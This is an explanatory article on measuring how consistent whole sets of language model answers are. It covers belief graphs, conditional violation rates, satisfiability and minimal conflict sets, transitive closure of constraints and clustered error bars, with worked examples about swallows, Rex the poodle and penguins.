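# Scoring the consistency of whole sets of language model answers

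## What does it mean to score a set of answers?

The usual way to test a language model is to ask it questions and count the right answers, marking each one separately. In set-level consistency scoring, a tester asks the model a batch of related questions and scores the whole batch on whether the answers fit together. For example, if the model says that a swallow is a bird, the tester checks whether it also says that the swallow has wings, and whether it also calls the swallow a fish.

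A tester can compute the score from the answers and some rules about how the truth of one statement bears on the truth of another, even where nobody knows the right answers. But a model can get a perfect score even if all its answers are wrong.

A tester might want to know three things about a batch of answers: how many rules the answers break, whether they could all be true together, and, if not, how many would have to change before they could. The same batch can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, if the answers break only one rule among hundreds, the violation count is tiny, but the answers and rules still cannot all hold.

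Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, point out that most tests of logical reasoning mark one answer per problem. Such tests miss cases where a model gets a single question right but gives incompatible answers to several questions about the same facts. This failure matters in practice because a doctor working through a diagnosis, or a lawyer working through a case, rarely asks one isolated question.

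### Answers, constraints and the belief graph

The notation that most later work uses goes back to *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), which describes a system that stores a model's yes/no answers and revises some of them. Each answer is recorded as a sentence, a label (true or false), and a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the system holds that answer, as in ("a poodle is a dog", T, 0.9). A false label commits the system to the opposite, so ("a poodle is a bird", F, 0.9) means that the system holds, with strength 0.9, that a poodle is not a bird.

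They call this triple a belief. The scoring doesn't depend on whether language models believe anything, so the word "answer" would be enough. A later paper, *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), uses a deliberately thin definition, under which a model believes X if it answers "yes" to the question "Is X true?". The paper notes that a stricter definition could, for instance, also require the model to say yes to paraphrases of X and to what follows from X. It prefers "belief" to "knowledge" because the answers may be false.

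The confidence usually comes from the model itself. *BeliefBank* used Macaw, a question-answering system that chooses between "yes" and "no" and outputs a number with its choice. With a chat model, a tester can ask "Is this true?" and read off the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes" or "no". The 2023 system took its scores from a model whose raw output bunched up near 0 and 1, and Kassner and colleagues rescaled it before use. A confidence of 0.9 shows how strongly the model leans towards an answer, after any adjustment by the testers, and doesn't necessarily mean that nine in ten such answers are correct.

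Answers can conflict only under a constraint, which is a rule linking the truth of statements. For example, "a swallow is a bird" and "a swallow is a fish" conflict only given the rule that nothing is both. In *BeliefBank*, a typical constraint has a condition, a conclusion and a weight. The constraint "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", with weight 0.8, adds a penalty of 0.8 whenever the system labels it true that something is a dog and false that it has a tail. X stands for any entity, so the same constraint covers both poodles and terriers.

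Constraints have weights because most everyday rules have exceptions. A set of answers may break a soft constraint, which has a finite weight, but with a penalty. No set of answers may break a hard constraint, which has an infinite weight. For multiple-choice questions, the 2023 system used a hard constraint that at least one option be true and a soft constraint that no more than one be true.

Together, these pieces form a belief graph, which Kassner and colleagues define as having two sorts of node. A statement node holds a sentence, the model's true/false value for it, and the model's confidence. A rule node holds a constraint and its weight, and lines join it to the statements it constrains. A rule may have several conditions, as in "if this and this are both true, then that is true". Drawings usually put arrows on the lines, but the influence runs in both directions. For example, the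 rule that birds have wings also implies that a wingless thing is not a bird. Statisticians call this structure a factor graph, a network that scores each combination of truth values as a product of local terms.

### A swallow with four answers

Suppose that a tester asks a model four questions about swallows and gets these replies.

| Statement | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A swallow is a bird | yes | 0.9 |
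| A swallow is a fish | yes | 0.6 |
| A swallow has gills | no | 0.7 |
| A swallow has wings | yes | 0.95 |

The tester also has five constraints.

| Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|
| If it is a bird, it has wings | 0.8 |
| If it is a fish, it has gills | 0.8 |
| If it has gills, it is a fish | 0.8 |
| If it is a bird, it is not a fish | 1.0 |
| If it is a fish, it is not a bird | 1.0 |

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but the swallow comes from *BeliefBank*. Its opening figure shows a model that answers "yes" when asked whether a swallow has gills, and a system that has to discard the belief that a swallow is a fish. An earlier version of the work, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), uses ten facts about swallows, four of which the model gets wrong on its own.

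The 0.7 beside "has gills" is the model's confidence that a swallow does not have gills. The bird and fish rules have a high weight of 1.0, but a set of answers that breaks one is penalized by 1.0 rather than ruled out. The lower weight of 0.8 makes sense at least for the rule that runs from gills to fish, since tadpoles have gills but are not fish.

The last two rules are logically equivalent, since "if it is a bird, it is not a fish" and "if it is a fish, it is not a bird" both rule out only the case where something is a bird and a fish. Kassner and colleagues write mutual exclusion as two rules, one in each direction. This affects the score because their measure counts only rules whose condition the model accepts, and a model may accept one condition without the other.

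Four answers can satisfy all five constraints and still all be false. For example, a model could answer that the swallow is a fish, has gills, is not a bird, and has no wings. A consistency score on its own would rate this set above the inconsistent one in the table, which gets three of its four answers right.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

The bird and fish answers clash as a pair, and it would be convenient if all clashes were like that. A tester could then take the answers two at a time, ask whether each pair can be true together, and stop. Consider instead three statements about a pet called Rex:

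- Rex is a poodle.
- All poodles are dogs.
- Rex is not a dog.

Any two of the statements "Rex is a poodle", "all poodles are dogs" and "Rex is not a dog" are consistent, but all three together are contradictory. If Rex is a poodle and all poodles are dogs, then Rex is an ordinary poodle. If all poodles are dogs and Rex is not a dog, Rex might be a cat. If Rex is a poodle but not a dog, then some poodles are not dogs, which is false but consistent with both statements. For Rex, "all poodles are dogs" amounts to "if Rex is a poodle, Rex is a dog", so we can check all three statements by trying the four combinations of whether Rex is a poodle and whether Rex is a dog. None of the four makes all three statements true.

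| Rex is a poodle | Rex is a dog | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | "Rex is not a dog" |
| true | false | "All poodles are dogs" |
| false | true | "Rex is a poodle" and "Rex is not a dog" |
| false | false | "Rex is a poodle" |

Every row makes at least one of the statements false. Logicians call a set of statements satisfiable if some assignment of true and false makes them all true at once. Any two of the Rex statements are satisfiable, but the three together are not. To define consistency for a whole batch of answers, Salla and colleagues translate the background facts and each of the model's answers into logical formulas, join them all with "and", and call the batch consistent if and only if the result is satisfiable. An answer of "unknown" adds no formula, so a model that always answers "unknown" never contradicts itself.

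The table had four rows because it covered two statements. Each further statement doubles the number of rows, and the graphs in the 2023 paper average more than 350 nodes per question. That is too many rows to list, so a program called a solver searches for a satisfying assignment without trying every one.

Removing any one of the three Rex statements lets the other two both be true. A set whose members cannot all be true, but can once any one is removed, is called a minimal conflict set. (Logicians call it a minimal unsatisfiable subset, or MUS.) If the model had also said that Rex is brown, the four statements together would still be unsatisfiable, but they would not be minimal, because removing the statement about colour would leave the conflict in place. Minimal conflict sets are useful because they narrow a contradiction down to the statements that produce it, but logic alone gives no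 reason to reject "Rex is not a dog" rather than "Rex is a poodle".

Asking the questions in sequence can create the opposite impression. Salla and colleagues also track batches one answer at a time and mark a contradiction at the step where the set stops being satisfiable. With Rex that step is always the third answer, whichever statement comes third. The order of the questions determines which answer is marked, but it doesn't change the minimal conflict set.

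How far does the Rex problem generalise? He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles*, prove that every pair in a set can be consistent while the set as a whole is not. (They go on to build a method for finding and repairing such conflicts.) Their simplest illustration uses parity. Take three statements A, B and C, each either true or false, and make three claims about them:

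- A and B have different truth values.
- B and C have different truth values.
- C and A have different truth values.

Any two of the claims can hold together, but not all three. If A is true, B is false and C is true, then A differs from B and B differs from C. Each statement is either true or false, so if A and C both differ from B, they must have the same truth value, and the claim that C differs from A fails.

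The general proof by He and colleagues replaces the two truth values with a larger set of labels, one fewer than the number of things to be labeled. For example, the labels could be the nine rooms of a hotel with ten guests, where for every pair of guests there is a claim that the two sleep in different rooms. Any two of these 45 claims can be true together, but they cannot all be true.

Checking triples instead of pairs does not fix the method. Removing any one of the 45 claims lets the two guests it concerned share a room, so the other 44 can all be true. The minimal conflict set is therefore the entire list, and checking every group of 44 claims would reveal no inconsistency. Since the number of guests can be arbitrarily large, no fixed group size is enough to catch every conflict of this kind.

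This example does not show that such conflicts are common in real batches. He and colleagues assume that conflicts in practice involve only a few claims, and in the test clusters they built from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, every planted contradiction was between two claims, so pairwise checks would catch it. But conflicts among three claims can arise naturally. Their synthetic data includes loops in time, where one event comes before a second, the second before a third, and the third before the first. Reports that each mention only two of the events could produce such a loop without any two reports disagreeing.

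Where the rules are kept also matters. In the swallow example, the tester wrote the constraints in a separate list and all four statements have answers, so checking each rule in turn will find every inconsistency. In the Rex example, the rule about poodles is itself one of the model's answers, so the tester has no such list to check. A similar difficulty arises when rules connect two answers only through a statement that nobody put to the model.

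Making each answer more reliable separately does not help either. A common technique, called self-consistency, is to ask the model the same question several times and keep the majority answer. Salla and colleagues observe that the resulting set can still be inconsistent, because each vote is independent. Suppose, for example, that a model answers all three Rex questions in each of three separate runs.

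| Run | Is Rex a poodle? | Are all poodles dogs? | Is Rex a dog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each run is consistent on its own terms. The majority answers are exactly the three statements that cannot all be true.

### Ancestry in belief maintenance

Most of these ideas predate language models. Kassner and colleagues trace them to John McCarthy, who in 1959 envisaged a machine that would hold its beliefs as formal propositions and reason about what follows from them. By the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers were building truth maintenance systems (TMSs), which work alongside a problem solver. The problem solver draws inferences, and the TMS records what each one depends on so that it can restore consistency when a contradiction appears. *An assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a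 system that manipulates whole sets of assumptions as well as the justifications for single conclusions. The literature on TMSs calls a contradictory set of assumptions a "nogood", and a nogood with no superfluous assumptions is an older name for a minimal conflict set.

Philosophers and logicians were meanwhile working on belief revision, the question of what to give up when new information contradicts what one already accepts. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson gave the classic account in 1985, based on the principle of changing as little as possible. Salla and colleagues cite it as the source of their count of how many answers a model would have to revise. The principle can allow more than one revision. For example, someone who believes that Rex is a poodle and that all poodles are dogs, and then learns that Rex is not a dog, can restore consistency by dropping either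 belief, and both changes are equally small. Confidence in each belief offers a way to choose which to drop.

The most similar method, which *BeliefBank* acknowledges as a close analogy, comes from work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about entities and their relations. Programs that extract such facts from text make many mistakes. *Knowledge Graph Identification* (Pujara, Miao and colleagues, 2013) proposed deciding which candidate facts to keep by reasoning about all of them jointly, using the extractor's confidence in each fact and constraints on which facts can go together. *BeliefBank* has nearly the same set-up, with a language model in place of the extractor. However, Kassner and colleagues left the statements as ordinary English sentences and gathered the rules that link them largely by hand, from a public database of everyday facts called ConceptNet.

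## How are broken constraints counted?

The model's four answers about swallows break three of five constraints, three of four, or two of three. All three totals are correct, and they differ because testers disagree about which constraints to count.

| Constraint | Does the model accept the condition? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If it is a bird, it has wings | yes | holds |
| If it is a fish, it has gills | yes | broken |
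| If it has gills, it is a fish | no | nothing to test |
| If it is a bird, it is not a fish | yes | broken |
| If it is a fish, it is not a bird | yes | broken |

The simplest score is the unconditional violation rate, which is the number of broken constraints divided by the total number of constraints, here 3/5 = 0.6. Its flaw is that it includes rules the model had no chance to break. The model denied that a swallow has gills, so it could not break the rule that anything with gills is a fish, and that rule counts as satisfied. A long list of constraints contains many such rules, and they lower the rate. If the tester adds ten rules about what follows from being a tree, and the model says that a swallow is not a tree, the rate falls from 3/5 to 3/15, although the answers about birds and fish are as contradictory as before.

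Most work on language models therefore uses the conditional violation rate, written τ (the Greek letter tau):

τ = broken constraints ÷ constraints whose condition the model accepts

For the swallow, τ is 3/4, or 0.75. Kassner and colleagues report 1 − τ, which they call consistency, so the swallow answers have a consistency of 0.25. A constraint with several conditions is counted only if the model accepts all of them.

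The formula leaves out the weights. A broken rule with many exceptions adds as much to τ as a broken rule with none. As a result, a model that answers truthfully can still score above zero. For example, correct answers about penguins would break the rule "if it is a bird, it can fly".

The formula also doesn't specify how to treat questions the tester never asked. Suppose the tester drops the question about gills. The model still accepts that a swallow is a fish, so the rule that fish have gills still applies, but there is no answer to check it against. Kassner and colleagues define a violation as a constraint whose condition the model believes and whose conclusion it does not believe. Taken literally, this counts the gills rule as violated, and τ stays at 3/4. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and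 colleagues, 2022) counts a constraint only if the model has answered both its condition and its conclusion, which gives 2/3. This seems the better rule, since a missing answer doesn't contradict anything.

### Two measures called τ

The name τ comes from Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, but they did not count individual constraints. They counted groups of examples. Their paper defines two rates:

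ρ = groups in which the model breaks at least one constraint ÷ all groups

τ = groups in which the model breaks at least one constraint ÷ groups in which it accepts at least one condition

Suppose a tester asks a model about a swallow, a poodle and an axolotl, and treats the answers about each animal as a group. The swallow answers contradict each other. For the poodle, the model accepts some conditions and breaks no constraints. For the axolotl, it says no to every question. Then ρ is 1/3, because one of the three groups breaks a constraint, and τ is 1/2, because the axolotl group is left out of the denominator. Both figures would be the same whether the swallow answers broke one constraint or three.

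Li and colleagues tested models for natural language inference (NLI), the task of labeling a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. One of their constraints was symmetry: if sentence P contradicts sentence H, then H contradicts P. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on two standard NLI datasets and ran it on 100,000 pairs of sentences in both orders. It broke the symmetry rule on 18.1% of all pairs (ρ). Most pairs could not break the rule because BERT labeled neither order a contradiction. Among the pairs where it labeled at least one order a contradiction, it broke the rule 59.6% of the time (τ).

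Counting constraints instead of groups would lower this figure considerably. Suppose the model saw a contradiction in at least one order for 1,000 pairs. If the published figure follows the published formula, the model saw it in only one order for 596 pairs and in both orders for 404. Symmetry gives each pair two rules, one for each direction, so the model's answers met the conditions of 596 + 808 = 1,404 rules and broke 596 of them. The τ of Kassner and colleagues would be 596/1,404, or about 42%. The same answers could therefore give a τ of 60% in one paper and 42% in another.

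Li and colleagues recommend reporting both rates, and their results show why. When they trained BERT on only 5% of the labeled examples, a second round of training on the same data lowered ρ on the symmetry rule from 25.3% to 22.1% but raised τ from 62.4% to 67.1%. ρ fell because the model predicted contradictions for fewer pairs. The share of pairs in which it predicted any contradiction, which is ρ divided by τ, fell from about 41% to about 33%.

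The choice between ρ and τ makes no difference when every constraint comes from a correct label. A correct label can be treated as a constraint whose condition always holds, such as "whatever else is true, this pair is a contradiction". Both rates then equal the ordinary error rate, which is why Li and colleagues present inconsistency as a generalization of error.

### The same rule in different words

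Since the fish and bird rules are equivalent, a model that breaks one always breaks the other. If the tester counts the pair as one constraint, the model accepts three conditions and breaks two rules, and τ falls from 0.75 to 2/3.

Writing each mutual exclusion as two constraints can raise τ but never lower it, because a broken exclusion then counts twice and a respected one counts once. A model that calls something both a bird and a fish accepts both conditions and breaks both constraints, which adds two to the numerator and two to the denominator. A model that calls it a bird and not a fish accepts one condition and breaks neither constraint, which adds one to the denominator. In the BeliefBank dataset, 776 of the 2,612 constraints are mutual exclusions written this way, and the other 1,836 are implications such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Counting each exclusion once would leave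 2,224 constraints.

The value of τ also depends on the direction in which an implication is written. "If it is a bird, it has wings" is logically equivalent to "if it has no wings, it is not a bird", but the model accepts the condition of the first version and rejects the condition of the second. If the tester had used the second version, the one rule that the swallow answers satisfy would not have been counted in the denominator, and τ would have been 3/3 = 1. A broken implication is counted in either direction, because a model that accepts the condition and denies the conclusion accepts the conditions of both versions. Only satisfied implications can be counted in one direction and left out in the other.

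Database researchers faced this problem earlier, because a database can break its own integrity rules, for example by listing one city in two countries, and people who clean databases want to know how far from consistent they are. *Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases* (Livshits, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) requires any such measure to give the same number for logically equivalent sets of rules. τ does not meet this requirement, and neither does the unconditional rate, which falls from 3/5 to 2/4 when the exclusion counts once. τ is still usable, but two values of τ are comparable only if they come from the same list of rules in the same wording.

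### Good scores for bad answers

A model that answers no to every question accepts none of the five swallow conditions, so it breaks no constraints and its unconditional rate is zero. Its τ is 0/0, which is undefined, and a program that reports it as zero gives the model a perfect score.

To discourage the trivial solution in which everything is false, Kassner and colleagues supplemented their forward rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", with weaker backward rules, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or...", listing every animal in their data that has one. If a model answers that a poodle has a tail but is none of the listed animals, it breaks a backward rule but no forward rule. But a backward rule applies only when the model answers yes to its condition, so a model that answers no to everything, including whether the poodle has a tail, still breaks no rules.

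The 2023 system of Kassner and colleagues has rules that a model cannot avoid by refusing to accept a condition. For each statement, the system generates the negation and requires exactly one of the two to be true. A model that denies both "the sky is blue" and "the sky is not blue" breaks this constraint. Denying every option of a multiple-choice question likewise breaks the hard constraint that at least one be true.

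An answerer that responds at random can also get a good τ. Suppose it says yes to each statement independently with probability p. It accepts the condition of an implication with probability p, and it breaks the implication when it says yes to the condition and no to the conclusion, which happens with probability p(1 − p). Over many implications, τ is therefore about p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p. It breaks a mutual exclusion when it says yes to both statements, which happens with probability p², so τ is about p²/p = p.

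A model that answers yes at random nine times in ten breaks about 10% of the implications that apply and about 90% of the exclusions, so its overall score depends on the mix of rules. With BeliefBank's 1,836 implications and 776 exclusions, its expected consistency is about 66%.

| Share of yes answers | Expected consistency (1 − τ) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 100% | 70% |

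So an answerer that says yes to everything would be 70% consistent. The raw answers of Macaw, the question-answering system behind BeliefBank, were about 72.5% consistent in 2021, and Macaw said yes far too often. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. The 70% and 72.5% figures are not strictly comparable, because the table assumes that the tester asks about both sides of every rule, while the BeliefBank questions covered only some of the statements for each animal or plant. Still, 72.5% is much less impressive against a baseline of 70% than against a baseline of zero. A fairer baseline would shuffle the model's own answers among the questions, which would keep its share of yes answers the same.

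### Scoring whole sets

Salla and colleagues score sets of answers, each about the same background facts, which they call a case file. Their main measure is the set consistency rate (SetConsRate):

SetConsRate = satisfiable sets ÷ all sets

A set either passes or fails, and the swallow answers fail if the rules are hard. A model's SetConsRate is usually well below what you might expect from its τ, largely because of the number of constraints.

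Two further measures apply when the model answers the questions in sequence. Prefix consistency is the share of steps at which the set of answers so far is satisfiable. In the order of the original table, "a swallow is a bird" is satisfiable alone, but adding "a swallow is a fish" makes the set unsatisfiable, and later answers cannot change that, so the score is 1/4. If the fish question had come last, the first three answers would have been compatible and the score would have been 3/4. The average over all 24 possible orders is 0.48. Prefix consistency therefore measures how late the first contradiction appears. This is useful for a person who stops after three questions, but the tester has to fix the order before comparing two models.

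Contradiction density is the share of steps at which a satisfiable set becomes unsatisfiable:

contradiction density = steps at which the set stops being satisfiable ÷ all steps

If nobody repairs the answers, a set can become unsatisfiable only once, so the score doesn't count contradictions, although its name suggests that it does. The swallow answers score 1/4 in every order, and four answers with several unrelated contradictions would also score 1/4. A set of five answers scores either 0 or 0.2.

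The measure becomes more informative when a system repairs contradictions as they arise, since a repaired set can become contradictory again. Salla and colleagues report densities between 0.12 and 0.22 for their repairing system, although 88% to 93% of its final sets are satisfiable. With about five questions to a set, the few sets that end in contradiction could add only about 0.02 to the density. The rest must come from contradictions that the system ran into and then removed. A high density for such a system therefore shows that much repair was needed.

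An answer of "unknown" never causes a contradiction, so Salla and colleagues also report how often the models gave it. The two models they give figures for answered "unknown" 16% to 19% of the time both with and without the repair step, so the gains in satisfiability did not come from giving that answer more often.

### Perfect consistency on ConVQA

An older set-level score goes by a misleading name. Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019), in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, studied models that answer questions about images. They built ConVQA, a dataset in which several questions concern one visible fact, such as "What color is the balloon?" and "Is the balloon red?". They call a model perfectly consistent on a group of questions if it answers every one of them correctly:

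perfect consistency = groups with every answer right ÷ all groups

This score measures accuracy with a strict pass mark, so a model can fail it even when its answers agree. Ray and colleagues give an example in which their model is asked about a small child in a picture. It answers that the child's size is "large", that the child is not small, and that the child is large. These answers are consistent with each other, but all three are wrong.

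Mitchell and colleagues, who use the same score, acknowledge that it leaves out wrong answers that agree with each other. They defend it as a useful proxy, arguing that the dataset's design makes any wrong answer in a group a sign of inconsistency. This argument holds when a group contains both right and wrong answers about a single fact, but not when every answer in the group is wrong, as with the child.

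Perfect consistency, the share of question groups in which a model gets every answer right, depends partly on accuracy. On the part of ConVQA that Ray and colleagues generated by logical rules, their baseline model answered 70.34% of questions correctly and had a perfect consistency of 36.25%. Groups in that part have about 3.4 questions on average, so if the model's errors were independent, it would get every answer right in roughly 30% of groups (0.7034 to the power 3.4). Further training on ConVQA questions raised accuracy to 83.16% and perfect consistency to 54.68%, compared with the roughly 53% expected from independent errors at the new accuracy.

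These estimates are rough, since the groups vary in size and the average comes from the whole dataset, not the test questions. But they suggest that most of the 18-point rise came from the model getting more answers right. If the training had taught the model to make its answers agree, beyond making them more accurate, the gap between the measured score and the independent estimate should have widened, but it narrowed from about six points to about two.

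Ray and colleagues also report "average consistency", the accuracy within each group, averaged over all groups. It is close to ordinary accuracy (71.36% against 70.34% for the baseline) because it differs only in giving every group equal weight, whatever its size.

### Why bigger sets look worse

Suppose a model respects each constraint with probability 0.98, every constraint applies, and violations are independent. With 50 constraints, the chance that a set contains no violation is 0.98 to the power 50, or about 36%. This chance falls as the number of constraints grows, so the same model looks much worse on large sets than on small ones.

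| Constraints per set | Expected τ | Sets with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 82% |
| 50 | 2% | 36% |
| 80 | 2% | 20% |
| 200 | 2% | 2% |

The row for 80 corresponds to the graphs in the 2023 work of Kassner and colleagues, which have about that many constraints per question. If a model's pass rate is 82% on a benchmark with ten constraints per set and 20% on one with 80, it may still break individual constraints at the same rate on both. The τ of Li and colleagues counts groups, so it also depends on the number of constraints in each. With 50 constraints per group, τ would be about 64% for this model, which breaks 2% of individual constraints.

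The calculation assumes that violations are independent. Without that assumption, τ puts almost no limit on the pass rate. Take 100 sets with 50 applicable constraints each and a τ of 2%, which means 100 violations in total. If each set contains one violation, no set passes. If all 100 violations fall in two sets, 98 sets pass. It's therefore worth reporting both τ and the pass rate. When τ is low, a low pass rate means that violations are spread across many sets, and a high pass rate means that they are concentrated in a few.

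τ has its own problem with size. A tester who pools all the constraints gives large sets more influence than small ones. If the swallow answers break three of four constraints and the answers about an eagle break one of 96, the pooled τ is 4/100, or 4%. Averaging the two animals' separate rates gives 38%. Neither is wrong, but a paper ought to say which it reports.

### Violations that share an answer

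Violations are seldom independent, because constraints share answers. Suppose a model says that a swallow is a fish but has no gills, scales or fins. With a rule for each of these features, the model breaks three constraints, and changing the answer "a swallow is a fish" to no fixes all three violations. Now suppose a model says that a poodle is a dog without a tail, an eagle is a bird without wings, and a salmon is a fish without gills. It again breaks three constraints, but they share no answers, so restoring consistency takes at least three changes. In both cases τ is 3/3. The number of changes needed is a separate measure, called the repair distance.

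Livshits and colleagues use a larger version of this contrast in a proof. They construct a database in which one entry conflicts with n others, and a further n pairs of entries conflict only with each other. With n = 100, there are 200 violations. Deleting that first entry removes 100 of them, and each of the next 100 deletions removes only one. Livshits and colleagues conclude that counting violations is a poor way to show progress in cleaning a database. Likewise, a fall from 200 violations to 100 in a language model's answers might mean one corrected answer or a hundred.

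They also prove that making a rule stricter can lower the count. Suppose a question has ten options and a model says yes to all of them. Under the rule that no two options can both be true, each of the 45 pairs is a violation. Under the looser rule that no three can all be true, each of the 120 triples is a violation. The model is further from satisfying the strict rule, which allows one yes where the loose rule allows two, but it has fewer violations under the strict rule.

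Shared answers matter for error bars as well. The usual formula for a standard error, which measures how far a score would typically vary with a fresh sample of questions, assumes that the observations are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows what happens when test questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. His correction adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

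(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1/n²) × the sum, over all ordered pairs in the same group, of (score of one − mean) × (score of the other − mean)

Here n is the number of questions. If the scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. Miller found that the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one on a reading test called DROP, and 1.9 and 1.1 times the ordinary one on two other tests.

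Constraints are naturally grouped by animal or, in the 2023 work, by the graph built for one question. Suppose a tester checks ten applicable constraints for each of ten animals, and the model breaks all ten for five of the animals and none for the rest. Then τ is 0.5. The ordinary formula treats this as 100 independent observations and gives a standard error of 0.05. Miller's formula gives 0.16, which is the better estimate because the test in effect provides only ten independent observations. BeliefBank has 12,525 labeled facts, but they concern only 85 animals and plants.

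The denominator of τ also depends on the model's answers, which complicates estimating its error. Miller considers bootstrapping, which means recomputing a score on many random resamples of the data, unnecessary except where the sampling or the score is complicated. τ is a reasonable candidate for this exception. The tester draws 85 entities at random from the original 85, allowing repeats, and divides the total number of broken constraints by the total number of applicable ones for the entities drawn. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a spread of values for τ. Each draw should take a whole entity, not a single constraint. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, has a function that resamples whole clusters.

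Even this may give intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few entities, as in a test of 5,000 constraints on ten animals. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, reports that the standard intervals fail on clustered questions too, and favors a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate.

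## What does transitive closure add?

A tester's list of constraints usually implies rules that are not on the list. In the swallow example, anything with gills is a fish and no fish is a bird, so nothing with gills is a bird. The transitive closure of a list is its rules plus every rule that follows by chaining them. If the list contains "A implies B" and "B implies C", the closure also contains "A implies C".

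The simplest way to compute the closure is to take two rules of the form "A implies B" and "B implies C", add the rule "A implies C", and repeat until no new rules appear. Warshall's algorithm, from 1962, does this more systematically. It uses a grid with a row and a column for every statement, where a mark in row A and column B means "A implies B". For each statement B in turn, it finds every row with a mark in column B and adds row B's marks to that row. After it has done this for every statement, the grid holds the whole closure.

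To chain rules that contain "not", the program has to treat "it is a fish" and "it is not a fish" as separate statements and add the reversed form of each rule. For example, "if it has gills, it is a fish" also means "if it is not a fish, it has no gills". Chaining "if it is a bird, it is not a fish" to this reversed rule gives "if it is a bird, it has no gills". Chaining only the original rules would not produce this conclusion.

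### When nobody asks about the middle statement

Suppose A implies B, B implies C, and a model answers yes to A and no to C. These answers are inconsistent, but τ (broken constraints divided by constraints whose condition the model accepts) reflects this only if the tester also asked about B. The table counts a constraint only if the model has answered both of its statements.

| Answer about B | Broken link | τ without closure | τ with closure |
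|---|---|---|---|
| yes | B implies C | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| no | A implies B | 1/1 | 2/2 |
| never asked | none that the tester can check | 0/0 | 1/1 |

When a model accepts A but rejects C, the derived rule "A implies C" is needed to expose the clash only if the tester didn't ask about B. If the tester did ask, the answers already break either "A implies B" or "B implies C", and the closure only counts the same clash again.

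When every rule links two statements and the rules don't contradict each other, checking the closed list finds every clash, however many unasked statements lie between the answers. Answers can clash only through a chain of rules that leads from one answer to the opposite of another (or of itself), and the closure turns each such chain into a single rule. Rules with several conditions, as in the Rex example, need a solver. A solver works without the closure because it tries both truth values for any unasked statement. Derived rules exclude nothing that the original rules allowed, so closure never changes whether a set of answers is satisfiable and affects only scores that count rules.

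### Scores that change while the answers stay the same

The closure of the five swallow rules adds "if it is a bird, it has no gills" and "if it has gills, it is not a bird". The model accepts the condition of the first rule and obeys the rule, but it denies the condition of the second, so only the first counts. τ therefore falls from 3/4 to 3/5, although no answer has changed. If the program had chained only the rules as written, it would have added only the second rule, and τ would have stayed at 3/4. If it had kept all the reversed forms, τ would have been 4/6, because the rule that fish have gills would count once in each direction.

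Closure can also raise τ. Suppose that twenty statements form a chain, each implying the next, and a model answers yes to the first ten and no to the rest. The model accepts the conditions of ten rules and breaks one, so τ is 10%. In the closure, each of the first ten statements implies every later one. The model accepts the conditions of 145 rules and breaks 100, so τ is 69%. A paper that closes its list of constraints should therefore report τ for the original list too.

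### Why chains of soft rules fail

Transitive closure can derive a false rule from soft rules, which allow exceptions. For example, penguins are birds and most birds fly, but chaining these gives "if it is a penguin, it flies", which is false of every penguin. Correct answers about penguins already break the soft rule about birds, and the closure adds a second violation. If the tester never asks whether a penguin is a bird, the derived rule produces the only violation, and it is a false alarm. Closure is supposed to help when such intermediate questions are missing, but with soft rules this is when it is least reliable.

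Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2015), in *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities*, treat a soft rule as a conditional probability, such as the probability that something flies given that it is a bird. The probabilities of two chained rules, on their own, put no limit on the probability of the derived rule. To get a limit, they add a third number, the share of A among all the things that are A or B:

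lowest possible P(C given A) = xy − (1 − x)(1 − t) ÷ t

Here x is the probability of C given B, y is the probability of B given A, and t is the share of A. If the result is negative, the limit is zero.

Suppose 95% of birds fly. All penguins are birds, so x is 0.95 and y is 1. If penguins made up half of all birds, at least 90% of them would have to fly, because the flightless 5% of birds could include at most a tenth of the penguins. If penguins made up 1% of birds, they could all be flightless, and the lower limit would be zero. The chain therefore gives a lower limit above zero only if penguins outnumber flightless birds.

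*On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) notes that reversing a soft rule is also unsafe. Most birds are not penguins, so "if it is a bird, it is not a penguin" is a good soft rule. The reversed form, "if it is a penguin, it is not a bird", is always false. The swallow closure reversed a soft rule in this way, the one from gills to fish. "If it is a bird, it has no gills" is true, but we know that from biology, and the chain alone would not justify it.

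What confidence should a derived rule carry? Li and colleagues list three standard formulas for combining degrees of truth, called t-norms, which they use to turn logical rules into training penalties. A tester could borrow them to set weights:

| Weights of the chained rules | Multiply | Take the smallest | Add up the shortfalls from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| five rules of 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
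| 1.0 and 0.95 (penguins) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

All three formulas give the penguin rule a weight of 0.95, when the right weight is zero. The last formula guarantees that the rule is true of at least 95% of birds, but this is unhelpful because it depends on counting "if it is a penguin, it flies" as true of everything that is not a penguin. In that sense the rule is true of 99% of birds, because 99% of birds are not penguins. The unconditional violation rate has the same flaw.

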